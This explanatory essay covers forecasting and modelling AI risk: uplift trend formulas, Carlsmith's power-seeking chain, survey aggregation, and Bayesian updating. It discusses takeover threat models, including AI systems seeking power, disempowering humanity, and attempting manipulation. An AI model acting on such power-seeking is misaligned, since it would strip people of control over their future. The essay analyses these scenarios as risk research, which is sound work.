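# Scoring and revising simple working models of AI risk

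## What a working model of AI risk is and how forecasts test it

A working model of AI risk is a simplified account of how or when artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Someone adopts it provisionally and states it precisely enough to yield forecasts. It may be a chain of premises with a probability on each, or a trend extended to some threshold. A well-known example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, based on the computing power of the brain. People build such models because the events that worry them most have no precedent, so there are no past frequencies on which to base a forecast.

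In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to events that AI causes or makes worse. One cause of such events is misuse, in which a person sets out to do damage with an AI system, for instance by breaking into a power company's network or making a pathogen. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it and they cannot stop or correct it. Either could end in human extinction or in a lesser catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or a ruinous economic loss. Whoever builds a model has to state which of these it covers.

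Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. They object that public attempts mostly stop at measuring what AI systems can do. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. This distinction matters for testing because most forecasts that anyone can check within a year or two are about the inputs.

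### Models, frames, scenarios and p(doom)

The parts of a working model are easy to see in a small one, such as the model in Young's *AI risk/reward* (2023). Young put 65% on AI matching the best humans at any computer task by 2040. If that happens, he gave a 19% chance to a world where five or fewer AI agents far outclass everything else and 81% to a world of many rival agents. He put the chance that the agents would avoid plans involving slavery or genocide at 45% in the world of few agents and 85% in the world of many. Many agents would also have to coordinate against humans to be a threat, which he put at 42%. After some further steps, he reached a 3% chance that AI kills or enslaves humanity by 2050. He had moved that figure part of the way towards the median of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

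The 3% is a p(doom), the field's term for one person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who thought superhuman AI was only 5% likely by 2040, but 60% likely to end in disaster if it arrived, would also report 3%, yet would disagree with Young about most of what anyone could observe in the meantime. In Young's judgement, trading such numbers is poor practice, and people should argue about the next three years or so, where forecasts have some hope of being accurate. Nobody can work out what to expect next year from the 3% alone, but with a chain of premises they at least know where to look.

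A model rests on a frame, the broader view that determines what its holder counts as relevant. One frame is that AI will soon automate AI research. Another is that AI is an ordinary technology and will spread at the pace of earlier ones. It is surprisingly hard to find a single forecast on which different frames lead to different predictions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. But Epoch also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to climb just as fast and still expect human-level AI late, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to how close it is. That person can make the same forecasts as someone who expects human-level AI soon, and both will then earn the same forecasting scores. The results for 2025 are consistent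 with this. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

Risk analysts call any causal path from hazard to harm a scenario. AI forecasters usually use the word more narrowly, for a single dated and detailed story of the future, such as AI 2027, which follows a fictional AI company through the next few years. Such a scenario is a reference path, not a probability distribution. Its writers can learn from it even if they think the whole story is very unlikely, as any long string of details is. The procedure, given in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), is to write the trajectory down, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.

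A forecast assigns a probability, or a probability distribution, to the possible answers to a question that will have a definite answer. Resolving the question means giving it an official answer under criteria written in advance.

### From a frame to an outcome

Take the frame that AI will soon automate AI research. As it stands it is too loose to be wrong on any particular day. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes it testable by way of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup at all, so the interesting quantity is the excess over 1. The group's simplest model assumes that this excess grows exponentially:

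$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is uplift today, $d$ is the time the excess takes to double, and $t$ is the time from now, in the same units as $d$. The model also needs the uplift at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave median estimates of 2x for uplift today, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the milestone. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach the milestone in May 2028.

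The date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. With that figure, the excess has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings, and the date moves later, to the spring of 2030.

The formula also yields forecasts for much nearer dates. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. So someone who holds this model should give roughly even odds that coding uplift at leading AI companies will be at least 3x in January 2027. Someone who expects the trend to flatten might give it 15%.

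Even that claim cannot be resolved yet, because it does not specify who measures uplift or how. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x on average. Experiments by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, implied an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x for open-source developers. Uplift can also be measured by value instead of speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from the gain in speed if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Estimates also differ in scope. AI 2027 depicted an uplift of 1.9x by the end of 2026, but for AI software research as a whole. A 2x coding uplift would speed up that research by much less than 1.9x, because a shortage of computing power holds research back however fast engineers write code.

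Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* (2025), a question on a play-money prediction market, shows how much a resolution criterion has to specify. METR's first experiment had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools than without. Traders forecast the equivalent figure for METR's second experiment. The market's creator divided the possible answers into bands and specified which band each boundary belonged to. If METR gave no figure comparable with the first, or published no study before 1 August 2026, the market would resolve "N/A" and no forecast could be scored. After a commenter pointed out that METR might report separate results for new recruits and for people like the original group, the creator added that the comparable subset would count, provided METR was comfortable making the comparison.

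In the new data, ten developers from the original experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken literally, the 18% result falls in the market's band for speedups of more than 5%. But METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. More developers than before were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The data therefore left out the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger. Although the market's creator had tried hard to leave nothing open, someone still has to judge whether METR is comfortable with the comparison.

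Predictions by AI companies often need to be made more precise before anyone can test them. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before it could assign the prediction a probability (about 6%). It also expresses a wish for intermediate predictions, which people could have checked along the way.

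### What the forecasts are about

The simplest questions have yes-or-no answers. Young attached several to his chain, including whether an AI would be fully running a hedge fund in 2030. Others are answered with a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

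The same survey also asked for a value on the same scale, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Asked for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Groups whose forecasts of the date were nine years apart differed by only half an hour on this value, so the result will do little to show which group has the more accurate view of the 2030s.

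Forecasts of values have the advantage of resolving soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another survey, in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve to at least that. Forecasters also predict company revenue, public opinion and growth rates. The criteria for these questions also have to allow for changes in how the value is measured. For example, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* includes a rule for what happens if METR replaces its set of test tasks.

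Some forecasts are conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts asking whether an event will happen with asking how likely it is if some other event happens first. The dates from AI Futures Project are conditional because they assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, a missed date would not count against the model.

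Harms are the hardest quantity to forecast in a form that can be checked. A threshold in dollars needs a rule on whether spending on defences counts towards it, and it suits a cyberattack better than a gradual, legal transfer of control to AI systems. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. So forecasters mostly test the early steps of a model. The complaint by Touzet and colleagues applies here, because someone could predict capabilities accurately for years with a model that is quite wrong about how capability leads to harm.

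### Scoring, updating and revising

People often confuse scoring a forecast with revising the model behind it. Scoring compares a stated probability with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster writing for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence made a looser comparison of this kind. Of the predictions registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025, those on benchmarks were somewhat too high and the one on AI revenue was much too low. These errors alone don't show what was wrong with the thinking behind the predictions.

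Updating changes how probable someone thinks the model is. It requires comparing the model with rivals, because an outcome can favour one model over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. Revising changes the model itself, such as by giving it a new input, an extra premise or a different curve.

A model can score badly on a forecast and still deserve more confidence afterwards. Suppose a model of misuse implies a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national payment system for a full day before the end of next year, and its only serious rival implies 2%. If the attack happens, the first model's Brier score is $(0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.81$, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster who knew nothing would have got by answering 50%. But the rival scores 0.96, and the attack was five times as probable under the first model as under the second. Someone who had thought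 the two equally likely should now put the first at about 83%. Dropping the first model because of its bad score would mean moving towards the rival, which the evidence counts against.

Suppose a model of loss of control rests on the premise that AI agents in hospitals do no serious damage because staff approve every action. It implies a 95% chance that a quarter passes without a serious incident, and eight quarters in a row do. The forecast for each quarter gets a Brier score of 0.0025, which is close to perfect. In a rival model, nobody supervises the agents, and they do little harm only because their abilities are still limited. That model implies a 94% chance, so the eight quarters favour the first model by a factor of only $(0.95/0.94)^8 \approx 1.09$. Then an audit finds that most of the hospitals switched off the approval step in the first month. The first model's premise is false,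 so it should be dropped whatever its score. Anyone who kept it would continue to expect quarters without serious incidents even as the agents became more capable.

Forecasters can revise a model before its forecasts are scored, and the headline forecast may not reflect how much the model changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes changes the group made to individual inputs in early 2026. It shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and reduced the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had also changed the model's structure, but the dates barely moved. It had added coding uplift and company revenue as two further ways to estimate the date, and allowed for the time it takes to retrain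 AI systems with new algorithms.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three routes gave him nearly the same answer. A small increase seems right because he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The August model had no scored forecasts at that point. Any forecasts the group made in the spring count only towards the record of the version that produced them.

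## Reasons for keeping the model simple, and what simplicity costs

The uplift formula has three inputs, and anyone with a calculator can find the date it implies. AI Futures Project also runs a much larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and reports that the two give similar results. So it's fair to ask what the added complexity is for. People who prefer simple models claim several advantages for them, and each claim needs some qualification.

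### The case for a small model

The most obvious argument for a small model is that people can check it. A sceptic can examine three inputs in an afternoon, but a bad number among a hundred can go unnoticed for years. But inputs can be hard to measure even when there are few of them. Estimates of present coding uplift run from 1.04x to 4x, and nobody has observed the 20x at which Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder. Modellers also tend to reduce the number of inputs by combining several hard questions into one. The doubling time in the uplift formula has to account for growth in computing power, better algorithms and AI's help with AI research, each of which might be easier to check separately.

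A small model should also make errors easier to trace, but only if measurements arrive along the way. Suppose uplift today is 1.5x, not 2x, and the excess over 1 doubles every four months, not five. Uplift would still reach 20x in about 21 months, so Kokotajlo's date would be right even though both inputs were wrong. A measurement after five months would reveal the error, because uplift would be about 2.2x where his medians give 3x. A second measurement would be needed to show how much of the error came from the starting value and how much from the doubling time.

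A small model also makes wishful modelling harder. Someone with a hundred adjustable inputs can reach almost any date through small changes that each look reasonable, while someone with three has to make changes big enough for others to notice. But even a small model is still fairly easy to rig when its inputs are matters of judgement. Changing the doubling time from five months to seven delays the Automated Coder by more than eight months, and the evidence doesn't exclude seven. Kokotajlo says he guessed his inputs without working out what date they implied, but his colleague Eli Lifland had already seen results from the simple model when he set his own uplift inputs. Writing the inputs down before running the model probably protects against wishful modelling better than having few of them.

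Finally, other people can put their own numbers into a small model and see what follows. This is useful in a field where one expert may give a claim a 15% probability and another may give it 80%. But it only helps people who accept the model's structure. If a model is built around coding speed, someone who thinks coding speed has little to do with when AI becomes dangerous can't express that opinion by changing the numbers.

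Simplifying a large model can also reveal which of its parts the conclusion depends on. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher built a more understandable version of the AI Futures Project's full model, with deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The researcher therefore suspects that extremely powerful AI would arrive even without the full coding automation and superhuman research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) that drive the larger model. The date is hard to compare with Kokotajlo's because the milestones differ. The broad conclusion still carries over, and that is worth more than agreement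 between two models with the same assumptions.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known chain of premises about AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do.

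Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
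| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and he expected testing to catch many problems first. He therefore gave the premise about difficulty only 40%. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, was far less severe than disempowering everyone.

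In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he left the six probabilities in the report unchanged. So readers can't tell whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner, to think them harder to control, or something else. The update lacks an important attraction of a chain of probabilities, which is that people can see where someone changed their mind.

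Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer however closely the premises are related, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. The common objection that the premises aren't independent is therefore not a problem if taken literally. But people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. A world where APS systems exist, everyone wants them and safe ones are much harder to build is already dangerous. If someone who fully took that into account would put the $1 trillion premise at 80% and the disempowerment premise at 60%, the product would rise from 5.1% to 9.5%.

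The number of premises might also affect the answer. If someone is reluctant to put more than 80% on anything about the future, the risk can be at most 51% with three premises, 26% with six and 11% with ten, whatever the premises are about. Carlsmith tried to test for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he already had the six-premise answer in mind and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

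When Carlsmith shared *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger replied that its 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many stages leads to a low number. Gregory Lewis defended the method. He wrote that good forecasters often break questions down this way, although the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. He explained that it works in geopolitics because people tend to be too quick to expect that, say, an altercation will lead to a war, and going through the steps lowers their estimate.

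Lewis's defence applies to AI only if people overestimate AI catastrophe in the same way. Bensinger thinks catastrophe is roughly what happens if nothing surprising intervenes, so in his view a method that reliably lowers estimates would make them less accurate. Carlsmith answered that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things have to be true. That seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle which mistake people are more likely to make here.

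Another drawback is that the chain of premises covers only one set of routes to takeover. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, and it might still take over. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound for this reason, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. In the forum discussion, he doubted that scenarios outside the premises made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, double the product, so the omitted routes could matter as much as any of the premises.

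Some critics would list the steps needed for safety rather than the steps that lead to catastrophe. The reviewer in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that Carlsmith breaks the problem down in terms of avoiding catastrophe instead of asking what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, similarly lists things that all have to go right. If six things must go right and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 47%. Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either description, but few people have consistent beliefs about six unprecedented events, and it's easy to assign 90% to each without noticing that this implies a nearly even chance of disaster.

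### Multiplying numbers nobody is sure of

All of Carlsmith's inputs are single numbers, although he was very unsure of them. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He wrote on the forum that with low-end and high-end values for the premises, he got anything from 0.1% to 40%.

Froolow, a pseudonymous health economist, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that leaving out this spread makes the risk look too high. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions, adapted from Carlsmith's, were about AI escaping human control and assumed that someone would eventually build advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied those answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric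 mean (found by averaging the logarithms and converting back) was about 1.6%.

The low results come from multiplying probabilities. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and no later answer can raise that product because a probability can't exceed 100%. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The arithmetic is correct, but 1.6% isn't the probability of a catastrophe. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the geometric mean is 1.7%. Yet about 15 out of 100 such worlds would end in catastrophe, so anyone deciding what to bet, or how much to spend on prevention, should use 15%. Half of those worlds are very safe, but that doesn't help much if nobody knows which half we are in.

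*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), contains the general version of this reply. For two uncertain probabilities $x$ and $y$,

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

where $E$ is the average and $\operatorname{cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive if $x$ and $y$ tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the average of the product is just the product of the averages, however wide the spread. MTAIR's modellers checked this with Carlsmith's numbers. As they added more spread to each premise, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved.

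Froolow borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when multiplying plausible estimates suggests there should be many. Spread changes the answer in that problem because they wanted the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one, which depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end. For AI risk, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so we want the mean.

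Correlation is a bigger problem for Froolow's method than the choice of average, because the random draws combine answers from different people into sets of beliefs that perhaps nobody holds. Froolow admits that the method is very brittle when answers are correlated. Suppose half of the respondents put 90% on each of two premises and the other half put 10% on each. Multiplying the average answers gives 25%, but averaging each person's own product gives 41%. So uncertainty might well raise the estimate above the simple product.

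I think the survey is more useful for locating disagreement. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the product of the averages was 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The experts differed most from the whole group on whether a misbehaving AI that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. Their average was 76%, and the whole group's was 57%. This difference accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap, since putting the experts' 76% into the whole group's chain gives about 25%, though Froolow suggests it accounts for almost all of it. Anyone can do this calculation in a minute, and it shows where more argument or evidence would help most.

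### Which input matters in the uplift model

A trend model has fewer places for error to hide, and it's easy to see what each input does. Solving the uplift formula for the time $T$ until the Automated Coder gives

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the uplift at the milestone, $u_0$ is uplift today and $d$ is the doubling time. The table starts from Kokotajlo's medians and changes one input at a time.

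| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---:|
| No change (2x now, 5-month doubling, 20x needed) | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 |
| 10x needed | 16 |
| 32x needed | 25 |

The threshold matters least. It appears inside a logarithm, so doubling the excess needed adds only one more doubling time, which is five months. This is one reason the group prefers uplift to METR's time horizon for this purpose. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree a lot about the shape of the trend toward it.

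Which of the other two inputs matters more depends on what "matters" means. An error of a given percentage moves the date more if it is in the doubling time. If Kokotajlo's doubling time is 10% too short, the date is 10% too early, about two months. If his excess uplift today is 10% too high, the date is less than a month too early.

But people are less sure of present uplift than of the doubling time. Excess uplift today is 0.04 at Kokotajlo's rough lower bound and 3 in Anthropic's staff survey. These differ by a factor of 75, which is more than six doublings, or 31 months at his doubling time. Uncertainty about the doubling time alone would produce a range that wide only if estimates ran from three months to more than ten. So in practice, present uplift contributes the most uncertainty, and a good measurement of it would improve the forecast more than anything else on the list.

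The two errors also compound, which a table that varies one input at a time can't show. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings the date forward by about six months if uplift is 2x, but by ten months if uplift is 1.2x, because more doublings remain.

Kokotajlo distrusts Anthropic's survey about the level of uplift but still uses it to estimate the growth, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. If staff always overstate the excess over 1x by the same factor, that factor cancels when we calculate the doubling time. It doesn't cancel if staff have become more enthusiastic over time, which I'd expect at a company whose staff increasingly rely on its own product. Staff estimates went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one of the models in use, Mythos Preview, was ahead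 of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's estimate is longer still, at five months, partly because he defers to other researchers who sense slower growth.

None of this tests the assumption that the doubling time stays constant, and no value in the table represents a doubling time that changes. AI Futures Project expects growth to look roughly exponential for a while and then speed up near the milestone, as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks. Someone else might expect growth to slow down because the last tasks are the hardest.

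### What 150 objects buy

MTAIR's model, which starts from Carlsmith's argument, is a good example of what more detail can do. It has roughly 150 objects, connected in a diagram that users can open and change. Users still enter six probabilities for Carlsmith's chain from today to catastrophe. Much of the rest of the model handles different people's answers, the spread among them, and broader reasons for trusting or distrusting the whole argument.

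Some of that is clearly worth having. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, and users can compare them side by side. The median of the resulting risks was 9.15%, but the reviewers' estimates varied very widely. A few entries are blank because the reviewer was reluctant to accept how Carlsmith split up the problem. Without explicit distributions, it would have been harder to see that the fall in the median in Froolow's analysis doesn't show whether the average risk fell.

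MTAIR's modellers also wanted to include "outside view" considerations, or evidence from similar cases. For instance, people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, so past warnings of catastrophe may be a reason to lower the risk estimate. The analogy with humans displacing other species supports a higher estimate. Users turn each set of considerations into a probability and choose how much weight to give it relative to Carlsmith's chain.

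Nobody has data for those weights. Suppose someone takes 9.15% from the chain and 2% from the outside view. A simple weighted average gives 7.4% if the chain counts three times as much as the outside view, and 5.6% if they count equally. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more weight than the default setting did. Making the weights explicit is honest, but the extra inputs are even harder to check than Carlsmith's original ones, and the resulting figure isn't obviously better than his.

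The workshop participants had a more promising idea for adding detail. They thought "advanced capabilities" was too vague and suggested splitting it into capabilities such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. They also discussed what would happen if the parts of an APS system arrived in different orders. If AI systems understood their strategic situation before they could plan well, people might catch clumsy attempts at manipulation and take them as a warning. If strong capabilities came before either, an AI system might do a single very dangerous thing, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon, without any plan to take over. Unlike a weight on the outside view, these different orders lead to different forecasts about things people could observe before 2070.

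The modellers' own example of a successful model comes from the Rigs-to-Reefs project, which considered what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and others had been deadlocked for decades. After they used a model to discuss specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. This is encouraging evidence that models can aid discussion, but I'm less sure how far it applies to AI risk, where people disagree about whether the central event can happen at all and can't inspect it as they could the platforms.

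### Deciding whether an omission matters

Every model leaves out almost everything, so an omission alone is a weak objection. A useful test is whether including the missing factor would change the forecast by more than its stated uncertainty.

Coding uplift may grow more slowly as the easy gains run out. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, then starting from Kokotajlo's medians, the Automated Coder would arrive after about 29 months, eight months later than with a constant doubling time. Someone who thinks present uplift could be anywhere from 1.04x to 4x can reasonably leave this slowdown out, because their estimate already spans 31 months. But if someone is confident that uplift is 2x and the doubling time is between 3.5 and 5 months, their estimate spans only six months, so they need to include it.

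If uplift instead levels off at 10x because some coding work keeps needing humans, the Automated Coder never arrives. No choice of starting value or doubling time produces that outcome, so even a very wide range of dates doesn't allow for it. Anyone who takes a ceiling seriously should estimate its probability separately, before giving dates for the case without one.

The test is easy to abuse, because with a range of 0.1% to 40%, almost any omission from Carlsmith's chain looks harmless. Small omissions can also add up if they push in the same direction. One factor that cuts the risk by a third would lower his product from 5.1% to 3.4%, and five such factors would lower it to about 0.7%. So it's worth considering the omitted factors together as well as one by one, and being suspicious if whoever left them out mentions only the ones that point one way.

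The forecast's purpose also matters. Leaving computing power out of the uplift formula may do little harm to a forecast that assumes AI companies go as fast as they can. But a government that wants to know how much a limit on computing power would delay the Automated Coder can't use the formula, because it doesn't include computing power. AI Futures Project's full model simulates training new AI systems with the computing power available, so the group can use it to estimate the effect of such a limit.

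## How evidence should change belief in a model

When the hypothetical cyberattack in the first section happened, belief in one model of misuse rose from 50% to about 83%, because the attack was five times as probable under that model as under its rival. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses. For models $A$ and $B$ and evidence $E$,

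$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Here $P(A\mid E)$ is the probability of $A$ after learning $E$, and $P(E\mid A)$ is the probability of $E$ if $A$ is true. The fraction on the left is the odds of $A$ against $B$ after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under $A$ as under $B$. In the cyberattack case, multiplying odds of 1 to 1 by a likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 1, which is a probability of 5/6, or about 83%.

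An event with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it is. The absence of an event also has a likelihood ratio, usually close to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Russia launches a tactical nuclear weapon. On the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries without a launch should multiply the odds of the first theory by $0.98^3\approx 0.94$, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.5%. It would take about 114 deliveries without a launch to bring the odds down to 1 to 10, but a single launch would refute the second theory. Likewise, a few harmless releases are very little evidence against the view that each new frontier AI model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

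Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if the events are independent under both models. Suppose a new AI system sets ten benchmark records, each 1.2 times as probable if AI is progressing fast. Treating them as separate evidence gives a ratio of about 6. But if one improvement in training produced all ten, the true ratio may be little more than 1.2.

### Expecting to be more worried later

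Before someone knows whether $E$ will happen, their probability for a hypothesis $H$ has to satisfy

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs a person might hold after finding out, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. So their expected future belief must equal their present belief. If they expect the average to be higher, their probabilities are inconsistent.

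People can still predict the likely direction of a change. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

Carlsmith applies this to people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even though they expected better models. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% otherwise. Their probability today should be $0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 10\%=42\%$. But before seeing the model, they may imagine that a scary one would only bring them to 20%, and so report 18%. They would then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that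 pays $100 in a catastrophe if the model turns out scary, because they think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case. Once they see the scary model, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

The averaging rule also limits how often a small probability can become a large one. Suppose someone's probability is $p$, and they give a chance $q$ of it later reaching $xp$. Their expected future probability is at least $qxp$, since probabilities can't be negative. Under the averaging rule, this expectation equals $p$, so $q$ is at most $1/x$. A person at 1% should therefore give no more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Anyone who adopts the figure of 0.00002% that Carlsmith takes from David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates, should be at least 99.99% sure of never reaching 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, so someone at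 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

Carlsmith found that he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated the risk at 5% by 2070, with a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be built by then. This implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed, and he realised that he expected to be more scared than that. The conflict he describes is about how dangerous the systems would be, not when they would be built, so it helps explain the rise to more than 10% that he announced in 2022 without changing his six premises.

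The mathematics is sound, but people can expect to become more worried without having reason to be more worried now. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that it is deadly if it exists. Their risk of dying is therefore 8%. They will probably learn a mile downstream that the waterfall exists, and the risk will then rise to 10%. The 20% chance of learning that there is no waterfall balances this rise, so the 8% estimate needs no correction. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position and should expect to become somewhat more worried. This reasoning would not justify a jump to 50% on seeing the expected AI system.

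Future beliefs also have to be worth trusting. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because that self will have more data, and he would also defer to it if it were less scared. But seeing something up close adds vividness as well as data. If a new AI system matches a description someone wrote two years earlier, and their estimate of the risk still jumps from 20% to 50%, then either the old estimate or the new one is wrong, though the jump alone doesn't show which.

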